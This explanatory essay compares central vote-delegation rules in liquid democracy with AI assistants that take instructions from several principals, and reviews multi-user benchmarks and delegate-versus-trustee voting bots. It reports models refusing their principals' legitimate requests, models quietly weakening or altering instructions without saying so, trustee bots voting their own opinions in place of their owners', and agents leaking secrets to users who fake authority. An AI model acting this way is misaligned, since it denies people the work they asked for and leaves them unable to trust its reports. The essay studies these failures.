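# Accountability and explainability in central vote-delegation rules, and whether their impossibility results apply to AI agents with several principals

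## Central delegation rules and AI agents with several principals

In liquid democracy, each person either votes directly or passes their vote to someone else, who may pass it on again. When people can name more than one acceptable delegate, a central delegation rule can use everyone's delegation wishes to decide who casts each vote. Brubach, Ballarin and Nazeer (2022), in *Characterizing Properties and Trade-offs of Centralized Delegation Mechanisms in Liquid Democracy*, compared five such rules and proved that several desirable properties are incompatible with one another.

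An AI agent (an AI system that acts on someone's behalf) can face a similar task when it has several principals, the people or organisations whose instructions it takes. It also has to decide whose instructions count, and for whom. Nobody appears to have published a proof that the voting theorems extend to this case, so anyone who wants an answer has to check whether the theorems' premises hold for such an agent.

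*Modeling Liquid Democracy*, a survey by Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos (2026), begins its history of vote delegation with Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll), who proposed in 1884 that election candidates could pass on the votes they received, though the recipients could not pass them on again. Gordon Tullock suggested in 1967 that citizens choose between voting themselves and naming a proxy, James Miller added revocable, issue-by-issue delegation in 1969, and Bryan Ford described chains of delegation in 2002. The German Pirate Party later used vote delegation through the software LiquidFeedback. From 2012 to 2015, Google employees used an internal delegation system to vote on meals, snacks and project logos.

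### Five people and one decision

A software cooperative has five members, Ada, Bo, Cem, Dora and Emil, and must decide whether to release a new version on Friday. Dora votes yes and Emil votes no. Cem delegates to Emil. Ada delegates to Bo, and Bo, who has no firm view either, delegates to Dora. Bo's delegation carries Ada's vote along with his own, so Dora casts three votes, Emil casts two, and the release goes ahead. Dora and Emil are the casting voters. (Most papers call all five people "agents". "Participant" avoids confusion with AI agents.)

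Brubach and colleagues take their basic model from *Liquid Democracy*, by the political scientists Blum and Zuber (2016). The model has four components. Everyone may vote directly. Everyone may delegate their vote on a single issue, a policy area or everything. Delegates may pass on the votes they have received, as Bo did. Everyone may withdraw a delegation at any time, which the literature calls instant recall. Suppose Ada reads the bug list on Thursday, takes her vote back from Bo and votes no. The no side now has three votes and the yes side two, so the release is postponed.

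In practice, Ada would not even need to recall her delegation. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2026) distinguishes recall, which a person does deliberately after losing confidence in a delegate, from suspension, which LiquidFeedback does automatically whenever a person votes directly. A suspended delegation resumes for the next issue.

Now suppose Dora does not want to vote either and delegates to Ada. Ada delegates to Bo, Bo to Dora, and Dora back to Ada, forming a delegation cycle. Unless one of the three votes directly, none of their votes is cast, and Emil, with Cem's vote and his own, blocks the release by two votes to none.

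Brubach and colleagues find three ways of handling delegation cycles in earlier work. Some models assume that cycles don't occur, for example by supposing that people delegate only to someone more competent than themselves. Some rules discard the votes in a cycle. Others break the cycle, for instance by picking one member at random to vote while the rest delegate.

People who run these systems tend to think the worry about cycles is overblown. Grossi and Nitsche (Nitsche co-wrote the book on LiquidFeedback's principles) argue that a delegation is a default that applies when a person does not act. If Bo votes, the software suspends his delegation. This breaks the cycle, and he casts three votes, Dora's, Ada's and his own. In their view, a cycle can only raise the number of votes cast.

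The number of votes a cycle still loses depends on how often its members vote. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six voters, each with a fixed chance of voting in any given election. Two of them, who vote 30% and 10% of the time, name each other as default delegates. Both stay away in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of elections, and their votes are then lost. Three others, who vote 80%, 30% and 20% of the time, form a loop that loses its votes in only about 11% of elections. Even the pair gain from their arrangement, because without a delegate the less active one would go unrepresented in 90% of elections. The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, people who choose default delegates strategically will form cycles. The practitioners therefore have a good case when delegations persist over many decisions, but in a one-off vote with no chance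 to step in, the three votes in the cooperative's loop are lost.

### Why several delegates need a central rule

When everyone names only one delegate, counting votes just means following the delegations. Brill, Delemazure and colleagues (2021) point out in *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* that letting voters name backup delegates reduces the number of votes lost to cycles and abstainers. If Ada, who is caught in the loop with Bo and Dora, adds Emil as a backup, all three votes can leave the loop through him.

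But extra arrows also create choices. If Ada accepts either Bo or Emil in the original situation, where Dora votes yes, her vote can reach Dora through Bo and count as a yes, or go through Emil and count as a no. The other four votes split two against two, so whoever picks Ada's path decides the outcome.

The rule takes a *preference graph* as input and produces a *delegation graph*. In the preference graph, an arrow from one participant to another means that the first is willing to delegate to the second and prefers this to voting. In the example, the arrows run from Ada to Bo, Ada to Emil, Bo to Dora and Cem to Emil. Brubach and colleagues also draw an arrow from each casting voter to "yes" or "no". The delegation graph contains the arrows along which votes actually travel. Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos call these two graphs the declared graph and the realized graph.

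For ranked lists, Brill, Delemazure and colleagues write the rule as a function. Let $G$ be the preference graph, $r$ the rankings people give to their own arrows, and $v$ a participant who delegates. Let $\mathcal{P}_v$ be the set of all paths from $v$ to some casting voter that visit nobody twice. A delegation rule $f$ returns one of them:

$$f(G, r, v) \in \mathcal{P}_v.$$

For Ada, $\mathcal{P}_v$ has two members, Ada–Bo–Dora and Ada–Emil.

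Brubach and colleagues sort rules by what participants may tell them:

- **One delegate.** Ada names Bo and nobody else. Cycles aside, the rule has nothing to choose.
- **Ranked list.** Ada names Bo first and Emil second.
- **Unranked list.** Ada names Bo and Emil and is equally content with either.

The same ranking of delegates can produce opposite outcomes under different delegation rules. *Depth-first delegation* compares paths by the rank of their first arrow, then their second, and so on. It sends Ada's vote to Bo and on to Dora, and the release wins by three to two. *Breadth-first delegation* takes the shortest path and uses ranks only to break ties. It sends her vote straight to Emil, her second choice, and the release loses by three to two. Supporters of breadth-first delegation argue that Ada may prefer a second choice who votes to a first choice who will hand her vote to somebody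 else. Brubach and colleagues reply that trusting Bo to pick the right expert is what separates liquid democracy from ordinary proxy voting. Ada's ranking does not show whether she wants Bo to pick an expert for her or would rather have Emil cast her vote.

Their deliberately small model covers one yes-or-no issue at a time and assumes that anyone who names a delegate would rather delegate than vote. When a rule cannot place someone's vote, the system might ask that person to vote directly, discard the vote, or use a backup vote given in advance. Brubach and colleagues leave this choice to the designer and do not count it as part of the rule. That is reasonable for elections, but the choice matters a good deal when an AI agent that can hold a conversation applies the rule.

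### What people may want from a rule

Brubach and colleagues treat transparency, explainability and accountability as related goals. All three concern how well participants can understand what happened to their votes, why, and what will happen if they choose differently next time.

*Explainability* means that Ada should be able to learn afterwards where her own vote and the votes she was carrying went. *Transparency* concerns the information she needs to choose a delegate and how well she can anticipate the effect of a change. *Accountability* is the control that participants have over their delegates, which depends partly on being able to take a vote away. The paper's example comes from Der Spiegel's reporting on the Pirate Party. In 2010, Martin Haase, a linguistics professor, had collected many votes from members who expected him to support an unconditional basic income. He passed them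 to another member, who voted against the motion. About 50 members promptly withdrew their delegations, and his support recovered after he approved a revised motion. The members could hold him to account only because they could find out what he had done with their votes.

Accountability in this sense conflicts with privacy. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) explains that ordinary voters need secrecy to protect them from bribery and threats, while delegates must vote in public if their followers are to judge them. It proposes splitting the roles, so that delegates cast other people's votes in public and their own in secret. Brubach and colleagues set the issue aside because, they argue, it tends not to depend on which rule is chosen.

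Their paper does not define *user agency* formally, but gives it content through two rights. Under the right to delegate, if a chain of accepted delegates leads from a person to a casting voter, the rule must pass on all the votes that person holds. Under the right to top rank, which applies to people who have ranked their delegates, the rule must follow first choices where a usable path of first choices exists. Both rights reflect a concern about how far a rule may steer the result by itself, as it did when it picked Ada's path.

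How much this matters depends on the purpose of the vote. Brubach and colleagues borrow a distinction between two views of voting from Blum and Zuber. On an *epistemic* view, the question has a correct answer, and a good rule tends to find it. For example, the cooperative should hold back the new version if it will corrupt customers' data, so a rule that directs votes towards whoever understands the database is useful. On an *equality-based* view, there may be no correct answer. If members disagree about who gives up their weekend, each is entitled to an equal say and to a delegate of their own choosing.

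Most real decisions contain some of both. A designer who aims for accurate decisions has reason to let the rule steer delegations more, and may care less about whether everyone who wants to delegate can do so. But Brubach and colleagues point out that a rule that steers heavily can hide the information people need to choose delegates well, and so may reduce the accuracy it was meant to improve.

### A shared assistant

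AI assistants usually had one user at a time until 2026, when workplaces began to share them. In *Bringing Claude Tag into Slack is about making AI multiplayer*, Hale (2026) reported on a single shared instance of Anthropic's Claude inside the messaging service Slack. Two months later, in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*, Nuñez (2026) described channels in which a whole team can watch and steer one coding agent. The company page for SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) describes an assistant that everyone on a team shares, with separate memories and private conversations for each person.

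Suppose the cooperative's five members share such an assistant, which has permission to publish releases. Dora tells it to release on Friday, but Emil tells it to wait. Cem has told it to follow Emil on releases, and Bo has told it to follow Dora. Ada has written: "Bo or Emil can decide for me, I don't mind which." These instructions form the same preference graph as in the voting example.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, give a general formula for an assistant in this position. With a single principal, the assistant picks the action that has the highest utility for that person. With $N$ principals it picks the allowed action with the highest weighted sum of their utilities. In slightly simplified notation, each action gets a score $S(a)$, and the assistant chooses the allowed action $a^{*}$ that scores highest:

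$$S(a) = w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \dots + w_N U_N(a), \qquad a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{F}} S(a).$$

Here $a$ is an action from the set $\mathcal{A}$, such as a reply, a use of a tool or a decision to disclose something. $U_i(a)$ measures how good the action is for user $i$, given that user's private context and level of authority. The nonnegative weight $w_i$ sets how much user $i$ counts. The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the actions in $\mathcal{A}$ that are allowed under the users' shared context and an explicit policy. The policy's hard limits forbid the assistant to serve a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more authority, or to reveal private information to people without clearance.

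Yang and colleagues fix the weights in advance for each of their three test scenarios. In one, authority follows a strict order, so a chief executive's instruction to halt development of a model overrides an engineer's instruction to continue. In another, only people on a list may see a protected resource such as a salary database. In the third, which concerns scheduling a meeting, everyone has equal weight and the calendars of required attendees are hard constraints. Yang and colleagues say explicitly that this tests obedience to a stated policy and that they leave the general problem of combining preferences for later work.

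A delegation rule is one way to produce the missing weights. This connection is an inference from the two literatures, not a claim by Yang and colleagues, although they list delegation, with ownership and consent, among the proper sources of authority in a deployed system. Suppose an action is worth 1 to a casting voter whose instruction it follows and 0 otherwise. If the assistant routes Ada's vote through Bo, Dora has weight 3, Emil has weight 2 and the others have weight 0, so releasing scores 3 and waiting scores 2. If it routes her vote to Emil, the scores swap. The formula does not determine which routing the assistant should use, and the voting theorems address that part of the problem.

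### Two places for an AI system

In the cooperative's case, the AI system has the same role as the central rule. It receives everyone's wishes and works out whose instructions count and where they go. We call this arrangement *AI as aggregator*.

An AI system can also take the place of a participant who receives votes or tasks from others (*AI as delegate*). This idea appeared earlier, in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, whose section on delegation to algorithms starts with voting advice applications, websites that ask people for their opinions and match them with candidates. A 2012 survey cited there found that 20–40% of the electorate in several European countries had used one in recent elections. The paper urges extreme caution about delegating to algorithms. Since nobody can stop people from taking such advice, it suggests hosting the tools inside the voting system, with public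 code and published statistics on how many voters rely on each.

In a later proposal, *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) goes further and imagines an AI agent for every citizen that reads each bill and votes according to its owner's preferences. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) reports roughly similar experiments, in which a language model received a written profile of a voter and a policy proposal, and was told to act either as a delegate or as a trustee. The model answered yes or no and gave a reason.

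How much a central delegation rule matters depends on how many people each AI delegate represents. Under Lavi's scheme, every bot has one owner and casts one vote, so there are no delegations for a central rule to route. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) considers a case in which users can choose among AI delegates, and one capable agent could gather votes from many users, both directly and through chains of delegation.

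One system can also hold both positions. If Ada had written "you decide for me" to the shared assistant, it would be casting her vote while choosing paths for other people's votes. People would object to a human returning officer who was also the most popular candidate, and the same objection seems to apply to software.

### When a theorem carries over

The impossibility theorems in this field all state that no function from a certain kind of preference graph to a certain kind of delegation graph has all of a given list of properties. They apply whether a person, a short program or a frontier language model computes the function. Where a theorem's premises hold, a more capable model cannot get around it, because the function it would need does not exist.

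An impossibility theorem applies to an AI aggregator if the aggregator's inputs and permitted outputs have the form the theorem assumes. The conflict then matters if the principals want the properties that the theorem proves incompatible. If the inputs or outputs differ, an altered version of the theorem might still hold, but someone would have to prove it.

The cooperative's assistant meets the test if it must act on the instructions as they stand and assign each person's whole say to one path, but it may well have other options.

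The assistant can ask Ada, "Bo or Emil?" Her answer would reduce her unranked list to a single name, so the assistant would no longer have to choose. But Ada delegated so that she wouldn't have to think about releases, and she may be asleep when the deadline comes. If she doesn't answer by Friday, the assistant is left with the original graph, and the theorem still applies.

The assistant could split Ada's say equally between her two delegates. Theorems that require one path per person would then not cover the output. In this example the result is a 2.5 to 2.5 tie, and the assistant still needs some way to break it.

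The agent can renegotiate. For example, Dora and Emil might both accept a Friday release to ten test customers. The set $\mathcal{A}$ in Yang and colleagues' formula can include such an action, while Brubach and colleagues' model allows only yes or no.

People give instructions in sentences, and "check with Bo, or with Emil if it touches the database" fits none of the three input formats. Someone or something has to translate it into arrows before any theorem can apply, and the translation may itself determine the outcome. A language model may also give different answers to the same input on different runs. It then computes a lottery over delegations, which a theorem about deterministic rules does not cover. Finally, a company may want its chief executive to outrank its engineer, in which case an impossibility result that assumes equal treatment of principals poses no difficulty.

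The comparison is simpler when the AI is a delegate, because the preference graph does not record whether a participant is a person or an AI. If Ada, Bo and Cem all delegate to one AI system, that system is a participant with their three votes, and every theorem about the surrounding rule still applies. But the graph also doesn't record whether delegates are copies of the same model, which could matter. If Ada, Bo and Cem each delegate to a separate copy, the graph shows three delegates with one vote each. A cap of two votes per delegate would forbid all three from delegating to the single system but allow them to use separate copies, even if the copies always vote alike.

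## How current AI agents handle instructions from several principals

Before the cooperative's assistant can weigh Dora's instruction against Emil's, it has to recognise that two people are speaking. The format of chat models makes this harder. Developers normally train these models on conversations with three roles: a system message that sets the rules, a user who asks and an assistant that answers. When several people share one assistant, the software typically puts all their messages in the single user role, with a name in front of each, for example "Dora: release on Friday. Emil: wait." Yang and colleagues call this a serialised format. None of the interfaces they tested offered a native format, which would give Dora and Emil a role each.

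Training builds in the same assumption of a single user. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to give one good reply to each conversation. In the preference training that usually follows, each reply gets one score for how much people like it, so the score averages over people who disagree.

The model therefore has to infer from the text who said what and how much weight it carries. The format lets Emil type a line that begins with "Dora:". A well-designed application will check identities and attach the names itself, but that protection is outside the model. Yang and colleagues also warn that a model with no explicit rule for resolving conflicts may favor whoever sounds most assertive or appears most often.

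### Published priority orders

AI companies publish rules for conflicting instructions, but these mostly rank kinds of principal. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, has five levels of authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next come system rules from OpenAI, then instructions from developers (the customers who build applications on the model), then instructions from users, and last, guidelines that context is enough to override. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants them some.

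OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* illustrates the difference between hard rules and defaults. Users cannot override the hard rule against helping someone make a bomb, but they can generally get the model to "roast" them, because the policy against abuse is only a default.

All five members of the cooperative are users, so they have equal authority. When messages at the same level of authority conflict, the later one overrides the earlier one. This rule makes sense when one person changes their mind, but in a group it lets whoever writes last decide, regardless of how many members support each side. If Dora's instruction to release arrives at nine and Emil's instruction to wait arrives at ten, the assistant should wait. If Dora repeats hers at eleven, it should release. If the application puts both instructions in one message, neither comes in a later message, so the rule doesn't settle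 the conflict.

OpenAI has a different rule for conflicts between two root-level principles, under which the model should default to doing nothing. Applying this rule to conflicts between users would not be neutral either, because doing nothing on Friday means not releasing, which is what Emil wants.

The cooperative can avoid both rules by writing its own. Whoever sets up the assistant could put a delegation rule in the developer's instructions, where it would outrank anything the members type. But the voting theorems limit what any such rule can achieve.

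OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, this version groups its guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the section on this value includes an updated chain of command. Developers still direct applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", so the later-message rule has probably survived.

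The equivalent document for Claude models is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Lawfare's notes for a podcast episode list its principals in order as Anthropic, operators (the businesses that deploy the model) and users. Operators can widen or narrow what users may change, but cannot give users more authority than they have themselves. This ranking also puts Dora and Emil on the same level. As the operator, the cooperative could presumably break the tie by telling Claude that Dora decides about releases. Otherwise, Claude would probably have to use its own judgement, since Lawfare describes the constitution as relying on practical judgement rather than rigid rules. Shany complains in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic also leaves unclear how its own guidelines, at the top level, rank against one another.

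### How well models follow a given order

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, Muses-Bench, to test how well 26 models serve several users at once. The users are simulated colleagues with job titles, temperaments and authority levels from 1 (an intern) to 10 (a chief executive). The benchmark covers three kinds of task, each with its own scoring method.

In the instruction task, the model sees everybody's requests together and lists which it accepts and which it refuses. Yang and colleagues derive the correct list from the authority levels and a stated overall goal. If $A$ is the set of instructions the model accepts and $V$ the set it should accept, the selection score is

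$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap V|}{|A| + |V|}.$$

Suppose three instructions are valid, and the model accepts two of them along with one it should have refused. It scores 4/6, or about 67 out of 100. A separate score, execution accuracy, measures whether the model then does what the selected instructions require, such as keeping a report under 100 words.

The access task lasts up to ten rounds, and most versions include people who try to get restricted information by faking authorisation, applying pressure or playing a role. The privacy score measures how well the model keeps information from people without permission, and the utility score measures how well it serves people with permission.

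In the meeting task, the assistant collects people's availability and proposes a time over several turns. The task succeeds only if the time meets every required attendee's stated constraints and the assistant has not invented anyone's availability.

Results for six of the models, all on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | Selection | Execution | Privacy | Utility | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
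| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The best models are close to perfect at picking out the instructions they should follow. GPT-5.2 found exactly the right set in only 11% of cases because it left out many instructions that it could have followed alongside the others.

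Execution accuracy was lower when users' requests conflicted than when they were compatible, falling from 94.2 to 86.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 92.4 to 82.0 for Qwen3.5-397B. Yang and colleagues conclude that conflict between users substantially impairs execution, but their control experiment makes this less certain. They gave four models the conflict cases as ordinary single-user tasks, with only the request of a top-ranking person. Accuracy rose by 11 points for Qwen3-30B and 6 for GPT-4o mini, barely changed for GPT-5.2, and fell by 7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the last two models, the conflict cases may simply have contained harder tasks.

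Yang and colleagues also gave the models a verified list of each user's identity, role and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7 points for Qwen3-30B but fell by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a clearly written rule does not guarantee that a model will apply it well.

Job titles can also interfere with how models rank instructions. In one variant, the researchers usually gave the highest authority to a junior employee or an intern, and explained in the prompt that authority came from owning the task. Three of the four models did as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly relied on the assumption that senior people outrank junior ones. In the cooperative, where every member is meant to have an equal say, this assumption could favour Emil if his messages carried the title "lead engineer".

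The access results show that a model can look safe by being unhelpful. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed almost nothing to people without permission, but scored only 60.4 for helping people who had it. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful but leaked more, and its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so the trade-off between privacy and helpfulness seems avoidable.

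A model's behaviour also depends on who else is in the conversation, though not in a consistent direction. GPT-5.2 served authorised users about 60% of the time when attackers were present and over 99% of the time when they were not. It leaked in 32% of episodes when it was alone with an attacker, but in none when legitimate users were also present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with its privacy eroding three times as much when other users were present as when it was alone with an attacker.

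The meeting task comes closest to what an AI aggregator has to do, and it has the lowest scores. Even GLM-5.3 failed in a fifth of cases. To test whether the scheduling itself was the difficulty, Yang and colleagues let a single organiser speak for everyone, with the same participants and constraints. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points across four models. GPT-5.2 went from 63% to 94% when participants disclosed their availability at the start. The models were much better at solving the scheduling puzzle than at keeping track of several people. The absolute figures depend somewhat on the simulated users, since using a weaker model to simulate them lowered success by 3 to 28 points.

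None of these scores measures how well a model combines the wishes of equals. The instruction task has a correct answer because Yang and colleagues ranked the users in advance. To calculate a selection score for the cooperative's dispute, they would first have to decide whether Ada's say belongs with Dora or with Emil, which is the question in dispute. The meeting task gives everyone equal weight, but it rewards only solutions that satisfy all required attendees, and no decision can satisfy both the members who want "release" and those who want "wait".

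A high score matters for a company that already has an authority order and wants a model to apply it. It would also matter for the cooperative once its members had agreed on a delegation rule. Someone would still need to test the models on that rule, because sorting requests by rank is simpler than tracing chains of delegation.

### One principal and an opponent

The refusals in the access task have a parallel in agents that talk to someone else on behalf of a single principal. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models in this situation. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles phone disputes for customers.) In their benchmark, PrincipalBench, the principal gives the agent a task and private information. The agent then deals with a counterparty who cannot see the briefing and may probe, flatter or invent a deadline.

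One of their examples is the sale of a used car. The owner is asking for $15,000 and would accept $12,000, but wants her minimum and her eagerness to sell kept secret. An agent that names the $12,000 figure has leaked it. If it agrees to $11,500 because the buyer threatens to walk away, it has capitulated. It can also weaken her position without giving a number, by remarking that she seems keen to sell, or it can include the secret in the written advertisement. Another group of test cases concerns confidential information about third parties, such as the names of witnesses. The last group checks for the opposite fault, where the agent refuses a harmless request from its own principal, such as summarising her notes.

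Li and Shi wrote 75 such cases and used 36 of them for the main comparison. They ran each under three system prompts, one of which had no instructions about loyalty. Two language models judged whether the agent had failed its principal, and a simple text search looked for leaked facts. Nine of the 13 models failed in at most 20% of runs. Three failed in 54% to 75%, and GLM-4.6 fell in between.

The three worst models mostly failed by refusing legitimate requests, though Li and Shi call the failure rate "harm". These models refused legitimate requests in 67% of runs and leaked secrets in 3%. The better group refused them in 14% of runs and leaked secrets in 12%. The contrast was larger on 24 new cases, where GPT-5's failure rate reached 93%. The two groups differed even without any loyalty instructions. Models from the same company fell into different groups, with Qwen3-32B in the better group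 and Qwen3.5-27B among those that refused too much.

The judging seems sound for clear-cut cases, since three AI judges agreed on all 60 runs that Li and Shi had selected for their obvious outcomes. That agreement is less informative about borderline runs.

They then tried to reduce failures with a system prompt of seven ranked rules, derived from more than 50 failed conversations, which held Claude Sonnet's failure rate to 19.4%. They also trained smaller models to imitate a larger model that had this prompt. In both cases, less leaking came with more refusing, or the reverse. Reinforcement learning towards a single score did no better. Li and Shi argue that this trade-off is a structural limit, but their evidence is a pattern across the methods they tried, which is much weaker than the impossibility proofs for delegation rules. A better training method could avoid the trade-off, and GLM-5.3's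 results on Muses-Bench, though from a different test, are some reason to expect one.

An AI delegate that votes for Ada risks capitulating to Emil, who has every reason to lobby it before Friday and whose sense of urgency may be real. The shared assistant is in a more awkward position because Emil is also one of its principals. PrincipalBench assumes that the agent knows whose side it is on. But when Dora and Emil both instruct the same assistant, each is the other's counterparty, and standing firm against Emil on Dora's behalf would be disloyal to Emil. The assistant needs a rule for weighing its principals before loyalty has a clear meaning.

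### Voting as a person would, or for their good

Lavi's plan in *One Person, One Bot* avoids that difficulty because each bot has a single principal. The bot still has to find out what its owner wants. Few owners will have read a given bill, so the bot has to predict what they would think of it, and it may also have a view about what would be good for them.

Political theory has an old distinction for this. A representative who acts as a delegate votes as the people represented would vote. A trustee votes for whatever the representative judges to be best. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them. (The word "delegate" is narrower here than in liquid democracy, where Bo may use Ada's vote as he likes.)

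*From Delegates to Trustees* reports an experiment on how much the choice matters. The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional Americans. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on these people's behalf. Ten of the reported proposals were on contested subjects, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five were on subjects where experts largely agree, such as school vaccination and carbon emissions.

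In the delegate condition, the model read a biography and predicted that person's vote. In the trustee condition, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the person, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. A formula then added up the estimates:

$$U_{\text{yes}}(\delta) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \delta^{t}\, u_{\text{yes},t}, \qquad U_{\text{no}}(\delta) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \delta^{t}\, u_{\text{no},t}.$$

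Here $u_{\text{yes},t}$ is the estimate for a "yes" in period $t$, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The vote is "yes" if $U_{\text{yes}}$ is larger. For example, a tax might hurt a voter now and help her later, with estimates of 40, 50, 60, 60, 60 and 60 for "yes" and 60, 50, 50, 45, 45 and 45 for "no". With $\delta = 1$, "yes" wins by 330 to 295. With $\delta = 0.5$, "no" wins by about 107 to 93. Whoever sets $\delta$ therefore has a good deal of power over the result.

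The researchers also tried a simpler version that took a weighted average of one short-term and one long-term estimate. They write $\alpha$ for the weight in both versions, but a high $\alpha$ favours the long term in the first and the short term in the second. They also asked each model for its own opinion of every proposal, without mentioning a voter, and call this the model's default.

On contested subjects, the models voted in line with their own default opinions more often as trustees than as delegates. Claude Sonnet agreed with its default 57% of the time as a delegate and 72% of the time as a trustee with a long-term outlook. For GPT-4o, the figure rose from 63% to 83%. Average support across the four models for more immigration to the United States rose from 59% to 92%.

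The change varied across voter groups. On contested subjects, agreement with the model's default rose from 19% to 62% for Republican profiles but fell from 92% to 86% for Democratic ones. It rose from 54% to 76% for profiles with incomes under $50,000, and only from 73% to 78% for those above $100,000. If a Republican's bot quietly acted as a trustee, it would often vote for the other side.

On subjects where experts agree, trustees mostly came closer to the expert view. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. *From Delegates to Trustees* treats this as the benefit that offsets the bias on contested subjects. But every model's default opinion already matched the expert view on all five of these subjects, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees reasoned their way to that view or just drifted towards their default, as they did on immigration.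 A fairer test would need subjects on which a model's default is wrong.

GPT-4o mini's votes on import tariffs were an exception to the general pattern. They agreed with its default in 64% of cases when it acted as a delegate and in 3% when it acted as a trustee, apparently because its estimates depended on how the researchers had phrased the proposal. All four models are old by now, but the two larger ones showed wider gaps between delegate and trustee on contested subjects, so greater capability may not remove the problem.

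The delegate condition is the relevant one for Lavi's plan, but the experiment can't show how accurate its predictions are, because the voters were fictional and there were no real votes to compare them with. The trustee results matter if bots start using their own judgement instead of predicting votes. Millions of bots built on the same model could then lean the same way, even if each citizen had their own bot. *From Delegates to Trustees* therefore recommends making any move towards trusteeship explicit to users, and warns that such a move could concentrate power in the companies that supply the models.

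OpenAI's current policy leans towards the delegate. The October 2026 Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked and help the user reconsider, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. This works well in conversation, but a bot that votes on hundreds of bills would have to interrupt its owner constantly, which would defeat its purpose of saving the owner's attention.

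Models sometimes override instructions without mentioning it. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business tasks each, such as drafting payment terms or a personnel policy, and counted how often they weakened or altered an instruction without flagging the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 43% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%. The other 13 models averaged 6%, and the highest rate among them was 14%, for Gemini 4 Neon. In human-resources tasks, the two Claude models changed instructions in two thirds of cases, compared with 5% for the other models.

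These were office documents for a single user, so the rates may not carry over to voting, but the results show that a model can behave like a trustee when its user has asked for a delegate. When AlShikh challenged Claude about 65 of the changes, Claude admitted in three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement. But someone has to notice a change before challenging it, and a manager who reads the draft has a fair chance of doing so, much better than that of a citizen who uses a bot to avoid reading bills.

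## Showing each principal where their vote or instruction went

A vote gets harder to trace as it passes through more delegates. Brubach and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explanation that a delegation rule may allow after a vote, and prove that a rule which closely follows people's ranked choices cannot allow the most informative kind.

### Three grades of explanation

A vote path is the chain of people a vote passed through and how the last of them cast it. Under *single-path explainability*, Ada can see one path that accounts for every vote she held, including any she carried for others. The weaker "Golden Rule" of Google's internal voting system lets Ada see the full path of her own vote, but the votes she carried may have taken other paths. Under *local feedback*, which is weaker still, Ada learns what share of her vote went to each of her delegates and what percentage of it supported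 yes or no, but not who cast it.

A rule that can give single-path explanations also satisfies the Golden Rule, and a rule that satisfies the Golden Rule can give local feedback, but the reverse does not hold.

The difference between the first two grades matters most for people in the middle of a chain. When Martin Haase passed on the Pirate Party votes he had collected, his followers could all judge him by the same decision. If a central rule had sent some of those votes one way and some another, each follower could still have traced their own vote under the Golden Rule, but Haase would have had no single decision to defend.

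Brill and colleagues use a related property called *confluence*. Take the paths that a rule $f$ chooses for all the people who delegate, and draw them in one graph. The rule is confluent if every such person has exactly one outgoing arrow:

$$\text{outdegree}(v) = 1 \ \text{ in the graph } \Big(V, \bigcup_{u \in D} f(G, r, u)\Big) \quad \text{for every } v \in D.$$

Here $V$ is the set of all participants and $D$ the set of those who delegate and have some path to a casting voter.

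Confluence and single-path explainability are equivalent as long as nobody's vote is split. If everyone has one outgoing arrow, all the votes that reach Ada go to the same next person, and so on up to the casting voter, so one path describes them all. Conversely, if one path describes all the votes Ada held, they must all have left her along its first arrow.

The equivalence fails when votes are split, because a person whose vote goes half to Dora and half to Emil needs two paths. Brubach and colleagues cover this case with a general version, which gives each person a list of at most $\psi$ paths and the fraction of their vote that took each one. They knew of no rule that guarantees a fixed limit above one on the number of paths.

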